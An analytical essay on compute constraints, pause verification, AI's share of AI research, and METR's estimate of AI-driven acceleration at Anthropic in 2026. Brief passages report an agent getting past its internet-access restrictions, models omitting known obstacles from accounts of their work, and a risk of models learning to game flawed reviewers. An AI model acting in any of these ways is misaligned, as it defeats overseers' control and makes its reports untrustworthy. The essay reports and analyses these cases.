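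Capability still grew enormously during those years, mostly because of reasoning and other later stages of training. Pretraining then improved steeply in 2026, which OpenAI attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and compute. So one use of compute can stagnate for years while AI as a whole keeps advancing. But OpenAI's total compute kept growing during that time, and a general shortage would leave less room to substitute one use for another.

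### Can spending keep doubling?

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their latest quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). Multiplying this growth of about 2.2-fold by the 1.5-fold yearly improvement in chips gives 3.3-fold, the yearly rate at which AI computing power has been growing. The match is partly luck, since not all of this money goes into AI, but it shows roughly how fast spending must grow to sustain the trend.

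Another year of 2.2-fold growth would be hard to finance. The five companies planned to spend as much as $828 billion in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*), so that growth would take their spending to about $1.8 trillion in 2027. In the latest quarter, they already spent $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in. Only Microsoft covered its spending from operating cash, while the others drew on reserves or raised money.

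The companies' plans don't suggest that their spending will double again. Alphabet expects to spend between $195 billion and $205 billion in 2026 and has promised a "significant" further rise in 2027. Microsoft trimmed its 2026 forecast in its most recent results. Without much more money from lenders and shareholders, growth in compute will probably fall below 3.3-fold, though not necessarily as far as 1.5-fold.

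Anthropic's share-sale filing shows the same problem for a customer, since Anthropic rents or leases most of its compute. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, left the table of total obligations blank. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports that an amendment on 2 November put the total at $895.4 billion, and Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that another on 10 November raised it to $900.9 billion. Press estimates had ranged from $518 billion to $807 billion because they relied on earlier documents and counted conditional deals differently. The final total excludes $150 billion to $175 billion of possible payments under agreements without a fixed price.

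The largest agreements, as described by Tom's Hardware and, for Google's amount, by Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), differ in how easily Anthropic can leave them:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only on default |
| Google | At least $121 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
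| SpaceX's AI unit | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | To May 2033 | Only for a serious breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $45 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |

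About $214 billion of the total is subject to termination rights or to conditions such as financing, buildings and official approvals. Anthropic owes most of the rest whether or not it uses the compute.

Judging by when its payments fall due rather than by their total, Anthropic has evidently secured about one more year of compute growth at the recent pace and would have to sign many more contracts to continue it. It spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or $22.4 billion at a yearly rate, and owes roughly three times that yearly figure, $70.7 billion, in the year to September 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $451.6 billion falls due before the end of 2030. That leaves an average of about $117 billion a year after September 2027, far too little for spending to keep tripling. The comparison is rough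 because payments and spending don't line up exactly, but Thezvi also expects Anthropic to need more compute than it has booked.

Whether Anthropic can afford this depends on revenue. It took in about $17 billion in the third quarter, a rate of $68 billion a year. That is slightly less than its commitments for the coming year, which don't include salaries. Growth over the previous quarter had dropped from 144% to 47%, and a small operating profit had become a small loss. But Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the share sale, so it is unlikely to run out of money in 2027. Whether it can cover its costs after that depends on customers spending much more.

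### Did the November market fall change anything?

Share prices of AI companies began to fall in October as investors grew uneasy about high valuations and heavy borrowing. Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia on 12 November, and the company's shares lost 23% in the week to 20 November, their worst week since 2008, according to Hindustan Times. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that the board reinstated Huang on 23 November under pressure from President Trump, and that the shares rose by more than 30% that day.

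A scandal at one company could do this because Nvidia helps to finance its own customers. It has provided $55 billion in equity investments and $111.3 billion in guarantees to buyers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to the analyst quoted in Hindustan Times, and it ordered its $390 billion of memory expecting them to keep buying. If a few large customers could not pay, Nvidia might lose money on its investments, guarantees and memory orders at the same time, which would leave it with less to support the remaining customers.

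There is little sign that the fall in share prices changed investment straight away. Microsoft trimmed its forecast, but did so before the worst of the fall. In Bank of America's November survey, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the large cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to increase such spending. PYMNTS found no planned cuts to AI budgets among 180 senior technology executives at large American companies, but it surveyed them between May and July, well before the fall.

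Contracts explain part of the delay. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months ahead, so a loss of confidence in late 2026 would mainly mean fewer new chips in 2028. Its agreement with SpaceX is an exception, since either side can cancel at short notice from early 2027.

Weak revenue at AI companies would threaten AI development more than low share prices would. On 4 December, shares in cloud companies fell after the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter. *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), an article on a German investment site, compares this with OpenAI's reported compute commitments of around $750 billion. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for OpenAI under a contract worth about $300 billion. If OpenAI took less capacity than planned, Oracle would still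 owe its lenders and would find it harder to finance further building. One missed target doesn't prove that this will happen, but this is the most plausible way a shortage of money could slow AI.

### A sudden loss of chips or power

A war, blockade or earthquake affecting Taiwan could interrupt the supply of advanced chips within days. Chips already installed would keep working. But when the stock of chips grows 3.3-fold a year, about 70% of those in use at the end of a year arrived during that year. A year without deliveries would therefore leave developers with about 30% of the compute they had expected.

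Algorithms would still improve, and if they became three times as efficient, effective compute would triple that year instead of growing 9.9-fold. If deliveries then resumed and grew at the old rate, AI would be delayed by about six months. If half of the efficiency gains depended on scale, the delay would be about nine months. However, a damaged factory could take years to replace, and a shortage that long would come much closer to a stall.

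A power shortage acts faster because it also idles chips already installed. A company would then have to choose between serving customers and doing research. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving customers in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and most of the rest on training, research and internal use. If it cut research to protect its revenue, a modest power shortage would slow the development of new models much more than the use of existing ones. Favaro and Clark add that any such shock would make it more expensive for laboratories to invest in future capacity.

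### Why a company finds it hard to slow down alone

AI companies can pause their work without anyone's permission. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its latest models' reinforcement learning for two weeks. In September it paused more of its work on its most capable models after an agent got past restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Each company was responding to a specific danger in its own systems. By late November, OpenAI had released new versions of its models, Mowshowitz notes in his weekly survey.

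Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something broader in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which echoes a July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. He argued for slowing AI improvement, not halting it, to give society more time to deal with loss of control, misuse and economic disruption. He wrote that progress would still seem fast. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies, and international cooperation. Thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that bringing in evaluators is the only one of these steps Anthropic will take alone, and that it will slow down only together with the rest of the industry.

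Favaro and Clark set out similar conditions for a pause. Several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check that the others had stopped. The agreement would have to define what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. They expect Anthropic would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did so. They argue that if Anthropic paused alone, another company would take the lead and the world would gain little time.

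This reasoning is sound within limits, but every leading company can use it, and if they all do, none will slow down first. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to prefer it. Two months after Amodei's essay, the company sold shares, partly to pay for more compute, and it will owe its suppliers even if the chips go unused.

Still, a pause in training might cost less than those commitments suggest. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it can provide, so it could let them use the chips freed from training. It would lose money later, when customers started to leave for better models elsewhere. A verified pause would remove much of that risk, because no rival would have a better model to offer.

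### Why a pause is hard to check

Favaro and Clark compare verifying a pause with arms control. Inspectors can count missile silos, but a training run is much easier to hide, and it uses the same general-purpose chips as ordinary computing. A data centre can look as busy serving an existing model as training a new one. Companies also have a strong incentive to cheat, since one that secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. Other verification regimes, such as the one for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, took decades to build, and Favaro and Clark doubt there is that much time.

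Few companies make advanced chips, and large data centres use so much electricity that they are hard to hide, so inspectors could learn roughly how much compute each developer has. That would make a limit on compute a little easier to enforce, but the limit would weaken as algorithms improved. If efficiency improves threefold a year, a model that takes 90,000 chips today will take 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after. The limit would have to fall every year to have the same effect, and the lower it fell, the easier it would be to hide a run that broke it.

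Pachocki's proposal avoids this difficulty by limiting what the training achieves, as measured by log-perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of text) that could come next. Log-perplexity is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower values mean better predictions. The limit applies no matter how few chips a company uses, and whether people or AI systems found the better method.

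OpenAI's figures come from its internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while the model that began to solve open mathematical problems scored about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. Pachocki associates each of these seemingly small steps with new abilities that nobody had predicted. He expects more new abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68 but says he does not know what they will be.

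He proposes that developers agree not to go beyond a certain level until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He worries that as early as 2027, AI could improve pretraining too quickly for work on alignment and monitoring to keep up.

Perplexity is a poor measure of some of the most important progress. As Pachocki acknowledges, it does not capture gains from reasoning. It stayed roughly flat between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit set just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly three years of rapid progress. Companies' scores are also not directly comparable, because they train and test on different data and their models divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity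 Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Google DeepMind researchers noted that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

The measure also doesn't solve the problem of cheating. A company calculates its score on a model that outsiders may not know exists. Evaluators inside the company could check the score of a model they were shown, but somebody would still have to make sure there was no other model. Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date. His post is still a concession, because competitors can learn from it how far OpenAI's pretraining has come, and negotiators can use its number as a starting point.

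Politics is a further obstacle to a slowdown. Trump opposes slowing AI and is relying on it for American economic growth. According to Business Standard's *Why Trump pushed to bring Jensen Huang back on top* (2026), he feared that Huang's departure could put the United States behind China. Huang also opposes a slowdown, which would make the chips he sells less valuable, and has become one of the business leaders with the most influence on the president's AI policy, according to NPR. For now, companies can at most coordinate voluntarily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the perplexity proposal as a way to carry out the standards that AI companies had promised to develop in their September accord with the White House.

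### What happens when a slowdown ends

If developers hit a technical ceiling, extra chips help them little, and progress resumes only when somebody finds a better method. In an agreed pause, developers already have methods that work but hold off using them. Suppose companies stopped all large training runs for a year but kept buying chips and improving algorithms at the usual rate. The first run after the pause could then use 9.9 times the effective compute of the last one before it, and much of the missed progress might arrive at once. To prevent such a jump, an agreement would have to limit how fast training grows after the pause or restrict chip purchases during it.

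Public test scores could look the same whether the cause is a technical ceiling, a compute shortage or a pause, because in each case the best available models would stop improving. At a technical ceiling, companies train with more compute and their models hardly improve. In a shortage, models still improve as much as expected for the compute used, but developers cannot get enough of it. During a pause, companies have the compute and choose not to train with it. To tell these apart, outsiders would need information about compute use and unreleased models, much the same information that inspectors would need to verify a pause.

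## How much of AI development do AI systems already do?

Automation directed by people and AI that builds its successors both require AI to do more of the work of making new models. By late 2026, AI already did a lot of this work. Its share depends on whether the work is carrying out a specified task, finding a method for reaching a given goal, or choosing the goal.

The broadest measure is the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September 2026. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and graded the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. The table gives the results for August.

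| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Everything, from identifying the problem to deploying the solution | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Most of a task from a high-level prompt, with a person supervising | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Less than this, or nothing | Less than 10% |

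The share at AL4 was below 1% in February. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic concedes that such measurements have no standard method and that letting AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. The share can rise because Claude takes over work that people used to do, or because staff start projects they would never have done by hand.

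About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. In a sample week in July, safety work received 6% of the compute for AI research but 12% of the compute for research that AI carried out. Measured by compute, AI's share of safety work was about twice its share of AI research overall.

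### Carrying out a specified task

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The figure had been in the low single digits before the company released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. It counts only lines of production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It is slightly conservative because the tracing has gaps and the remainder includes code that ordinary software generated automatically.

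The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, it wrote 6.4 times as much as the engineer merged per day in 2024. Even if Claude now writes everything engineers used to write themselves, more than four fifths of its code would be additional.

Some of the additional code was useful. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years, and Anthropic says such work would not otherwise have happened. But AI also makes it very easy to produce code of little value. For this reason Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90% of the code. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity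 gain.

Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they did not all agree. Anthropic also found that an automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its claude.ai service.

### Finding a method for a given goal

Claude succeeded on 76% of open-ended coding tasks, in which the engineer did not know in advance what the answer would look like. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two to three days.

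The Claude judge counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A session can therefore count as a success even if it contains a mistake that neither the user nor the judge caught. Engineers also choose which problems to give Claude, so the success rate can rise without any improvement in the model if they learn what it does well and give it more of that work.

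In a more controlled test, Anthropic gives each new model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

The comparison between models is sound, but the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was. Anthropic warns against treating that gain as a speed-up in real training. METR's agents gained no more than about 1.5% on code that volunteers had already optimised.

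The most ambitious of Anthropic's demonstrations gave agents an open problem in AI safety: how well can a weaker model supervise the training of a stronger one? The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. With a floor of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. Claude agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

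The agents worked about ten times as long as the two researchers, if each researcher put in a 40-hour week, but most companies would accept that at $22.50 an hour. It matters more that the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and agents need a clear score to make progress by trial and error.

### OpenAI and Google

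OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had developed an automated "research intern". It uses the term for a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). The company aims to have an automated "researcher" by March 2028.

People had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). The agents therefore did less than half of those tasks without help, and their unaided success rate across all attempted tasks must have been lower still, because the figure excludes failures.

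By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday, Asharq Al-Awsat reports. This counts the days agents spend on dead ends as well as the days they spend solving problems, so it doesn't measure results. In March, Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported that OpenAI's best model could solve only 8% of the tasks in a benchmark built from the company's own research and engineering bottlenecks.

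AI has also begun to help train other models. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's 81-page system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards, does not mention this. Other models played a significant part in supervising the training of GPT-6 Astra, a first for OpenAI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

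In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as its new frontier model. Its system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates it "High" for AI self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI released to the public to reach this level, and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capabilities as those that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capabilities, the level above, as those that could open up new ones.

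OpenAI based the rating on five tests. The model had to find out why research experiments at OpenAI had failed, write faster code for an OpenAI chip, shorten the training of a small language model, improve an existing model through further training, and compete on machine-learning problems. thezvi calls the improvement on the third test a huge jump but doubts that the tests are enough to give a good picture. OpenAI sets the goal in all five, so a High rating is evidence about the model's skill at finding methods and only weak evidence about its choice of research direction.

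The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. A researcher who supervises many agents relies on such descriptions, so these omissions could offset some of the benefit of the extra skill.

According to Transformer, Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one of its models had made its own training more efficient. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from the same year, uses a language model to propose changes to algorithms and code, and a program tests each proposal. As with Anthropic's speed test, a person has to define what counts as better.

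### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's closest attempt to measure research taste is a test of whether a model can pick a better next step than a researcher did.

Anthropic used sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended investigation, such as finding out why a model scored poorly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher made a choice that led the work astray for a while. It showed a model only the work up to that moment and asked what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's actual choice.

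Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. With so few moments, chance could move each figure by eight or nine percentage points in either direction. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Anthropic picked these moments because the researcher's choice had turned out badly, and the judge knew this when it compared that choice with the model's untried alternative. So Mythos Preview's win rate of 64% doesn't mean that it had better judgement than the researchers, and the 51% for Opus 4.5 is a poor score.

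To check whether the judge, itself a Claude model, simply preferred suggestions from other Claude models, Anthropic ran the same test on 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice had been strong. The models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time, which shows that it did not. But this time hindsight favoured the researcher, because the judge knew that the researcher's choice had worked. The 20% figure may therefore somewhat understate the models' judgement at such moments.

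The two results together give a rough idea of how the model would do over a whole project. Suppose a share d of all moments are detours and the rest are like the strong ones. The model's suggestion would then win this share of comparisons:

0.64d + 0.20(1 − d)

If one moment in ten is a detour, the model wins about 24% of the time. It would win half the time only if d, the share of moments that are detours, were 0.68. The formula is crude, because many real decisions are neither strong nor bad, and one long detour can waste more time than several good decisions save. Still, a researcher who always followed the model's advice would probably do worse than one who ignored it. The advice is valuable to somebody with the judgement to know when to take it.

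Even a perfect score would leave the largest decisions untested. In every session, a person had already decided that the problem was worth investigating.

### An independent test with unpublished research

Kirgis and colleagues, a team led from Princeton University, tested agents on longer projects, using the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike the data it was built for. The papers were not public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

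Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, and additional computing power for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for a conference. On a scale from 1 to 6, the agent's first paper got a 2 and its second got a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well, running hundreds of experiments and repairing failing machines with almost no human help. The team had asked twelve of its collaborators for predictions beforehand, and most of those who answered on this point expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The agents' first hypotheses were also good, and the reviewers said these resembled their own early ideas.

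The agents ran into trouble when their experiments gave disappointing results. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. The other tried six approaches, rejected all of them within fourteen hours on the basis of small experiments, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such approach could work. Its reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

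Both agents also had access to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper. That reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human experts. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used more realistic data but otherwise failed in similar ways. It also spent its whole budget in just over two days.

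The sample is very small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Several of the team's leaders were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they acknowledge. The agents also had only six days, much less time than the original authors had, but they left most of their budget unspent, so it isn't clear that more time would have helped.

These models are no longer the newest. The team also could not test the stronger Fable 5's ability to do frontier AI research, because Anthropic had deliberately limited it. But newer models have not clearly closed the gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

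The results conflict less with Anthropic's next-step test than they seem to. In that test, Anthropic showed Mythos Preview someone else's work at a point chosen because the decision mattered, and the model often spotted a better path. The Princeton agents had to notice such points themselves, during their own projects, and then abandon work they had already done. The reviewing agents, which saw only the finished paper, found faults that the agents running the projects did not act on.

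### Will research taste come with more training?

Optimists about research taste can point to the improvement from 51% to 64% in five months, and to other skills that models gained suddenly. Training could plausibly improve it too. An AI reviewer that could reliably tell good research from bad could supply the feedback for reinforcement learning, as Kirgis and colleagues note. Anthropic's next-step test could serve the same purpose. A laboratory has records of many research sessions, and it can hide the ending of each, ask a model for the next step and reward the better choice.

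Such feedback may not be good enough. The AI reviewers rejected both Princeton papers, which were bad, but they might reject good papers too. They were also too lenient, mostly giving a "weak reject" to work the experts dismissed outright. A model trained on a flawed reviewer's feedback could learn to write papers that score well without becoming a better researcher.

Feedback on larger decisions, such as committing to a new architecture, is also slow and scarce. Training on the small decisions within a coding session should help with larger ones if taste is one general skill, but it may do little if the larger ones depend on knowledge that accumulates slowly. Neither Anthropic's test nor the Princeton experiments can show which is true, because neither followed a decision for longer than a few days.

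John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that attempts to have AI models train and improve new systems had so far brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps, according to ABC News. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit worried about advanced AI, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps, based on Anthropic's charts of how much research AI does. But those charts mostly record work on goals that people set, so they support his view only if AI's ability to set goals grows along with its ability to reach them.

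The evidence in 2026 suggests that AI systems can do enough for automation directed by people, but well short of what they would need to build their successors. Models are getting better at small research decisions, especially when someone else has framed the choice. They are poor at redirecting a failing project, and their ability to choose a research programme has hardly been measured.

### What people still do

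People at Anthropic and OpenAI still decide which problems matter, which results to trust, and when to give up on an approach. They also write the scoring rules an agent uses to check whether it has succeeded.

These tasks take up less of a researcher's day than coding and running experiments once did, but they may matter more to the result. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a predefined score. If progress depends mainly on open-ended research, Anthropic's 26% may include little of the work that matters most.

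## Is AI making AI progress faster?

AI could do most of the work at a company like Anthropic without making the company's models improve any faster. Agents might write code that nobody needs, or finish experiments early when the same busy researcher still has to get to the results. To learn whether AI speeds up AI progress, researchers have to measure the speed-up factor, which is the rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, and then work out how much of the change AI caused. METR tried to do both at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026.

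### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Anthropic had invited METR to examine its data, and a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people did so from 12 August to 29 October. According to METR's description, quoted at length in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, the compute used in different kinds of training, headcount, spending on agents and staff surveys. The team also saw records of which employees had contributed to which advances.

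METR held about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews covered many subjects but left out the most sensitive ones, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant data. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees, who collected data, ran analyses and commented on the findings. METR believes they know more about measuring the acceleration than anyone else at the company. Its small team could hardly have made sense of so much data in eleven weeks without them, but this meant that its understanding of the data depended partly on employees of the company it was assessing.

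### A steeper line since October 2025

METR's main measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the number of points that new models gained per month from March 2024 to October 2025 with the monthly gain since then, and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one. At the later rate, Anthropic makes about as much progress in a year as it previously made in two.

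In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez uses Claude to illustrate two years of AI progress. In late 2023, Claude was a chatbot that could not look at a photo or search the internet. By late 2025, according to Anthropic, it could work alone for more than 30 hours and build a complete messaging app. As an example of progress in the following year, Rodriguez cites a mathematical problem that AI helped settle after it had been open for 87 years. There is no obvious way to tell whether this step was as large as the previous one, so METR relied on an index.

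METR gave several figures, and they describe different kinds of uncertainty:

| Estimate | Speed-up factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's AECI scores | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for the main analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

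The confidence interval covers only the statistical noise within one method. Different methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and an estimate of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists this range among the assessment's important limitations.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower result with other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how good its models already were, which would make the later growth look steeper than it was. In that case, the true speed-up is probably closer to 1.4. Or Anthropic's rivals may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would inflate the rivals' scores and make the comparison with Anthropic's own past the better guide.

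METR also says progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, Infobae reports. That would be a little surprising because, according to Epoch AI's measurements, reasoning models had already sped up the whole industry during that period. But Anthropic's progress may not have followed the industry's.

### A jump or a lasting change?

A single very good model could also make a year look fast. Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, was far ahead of the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the model's index score into a task horizon of 87 hours, up from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. The 87-hour figure is an extrapolation, and METR could not test it with its own tasks.

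Suppose Mythos Preview brought eight months of progress in two months and the pace was otherwise unchanged. Anthropic would then have made 18 months of progress in a year, a speed-up factor of 1.5, without any lasting acceleration. As thezvi acknowledges, the scores of public models, taken alone, fit this account reasonably well.

The unreleased models make a single jump much less likely. Anthropic finished training three of them, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If progress had jumped only once, later models should have improved at the old pace. But the estimate rose from 1.7 in Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 system card to 1.9 when METR included the newest unreleased models. The strongest evidence of a lasting acceleration comes from models that nobody outside the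 company can use.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI?

METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as it stood in October 2026. It reached this number mainly by ruling out other causes, and calls the judgement substantially uncertain.

The most obvious alternative explanation is compute. Anthropic uses more every year, but steady growth in compute produces steady progress, so compute could explain an acceleration only if its growth sped up. If compute alone drove progress, each tripling would add the same number of points to the index. If compute used to triple every year, doubling the pace would take two triplings a year, or ninefold growth. A change that large would be hard to miss in the company's training records. METR saw such records and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

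A wave of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough could each have started the acceleration. Rodriguez reports METR's view that none of them can explain why it has lasted so long. This argument is strong against a breakthrough or a new dataset, since either would improve one or two models and then leave the pace much as before. It is weaker against hiring, because additional researchers keep producing results for as long as they stay. The headcount data that METR reviewed are better evidence about hiring than the length of the acceleration is.

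Interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress, and METR found that AI's contribution grew during the year. Other causes probably mattered a lot in late 2025 and may have mattered in the spring too. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the advances in Mythos Preview came without significant help from AI. The 80% therefore describes the pace in October 2026, and AI's share of the whole year's gains was probably smaller.

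If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72. Without AI's help, the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI multiplied it by about 1.6. That is a large effect, but smaller than the doubling suggested in headlines.

An argument by elimination can miss the combined effect of several small causes. Suppose that hiring, data and better methods each made progress 10% faster. Together they would raise the pace by a third, and AI's share of the acceleration would drop from 80% to 63%. Other causes would have to make progress 45% faster to bring AI's share down to half. METR's weaker claim, that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, is therefore fairly safe if progress became 1.9 times as fast. If it became only 1.4 times as fast, other causes that raised the pace by 20% would account for half of the acceleration.

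AI sped up the research mostly by assisting people. Staff told METR that fully autonomous contributions had played a minor part so far, though METR saw some signs that they would soon matter more. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This kind of acceleration fits the directed-automation scenario. It is also consistent with the Princeton experiments, in which agents did the engineering well but wrote papers that the experts rejected.

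### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks and much of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Some of the most important findings did. METR also published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

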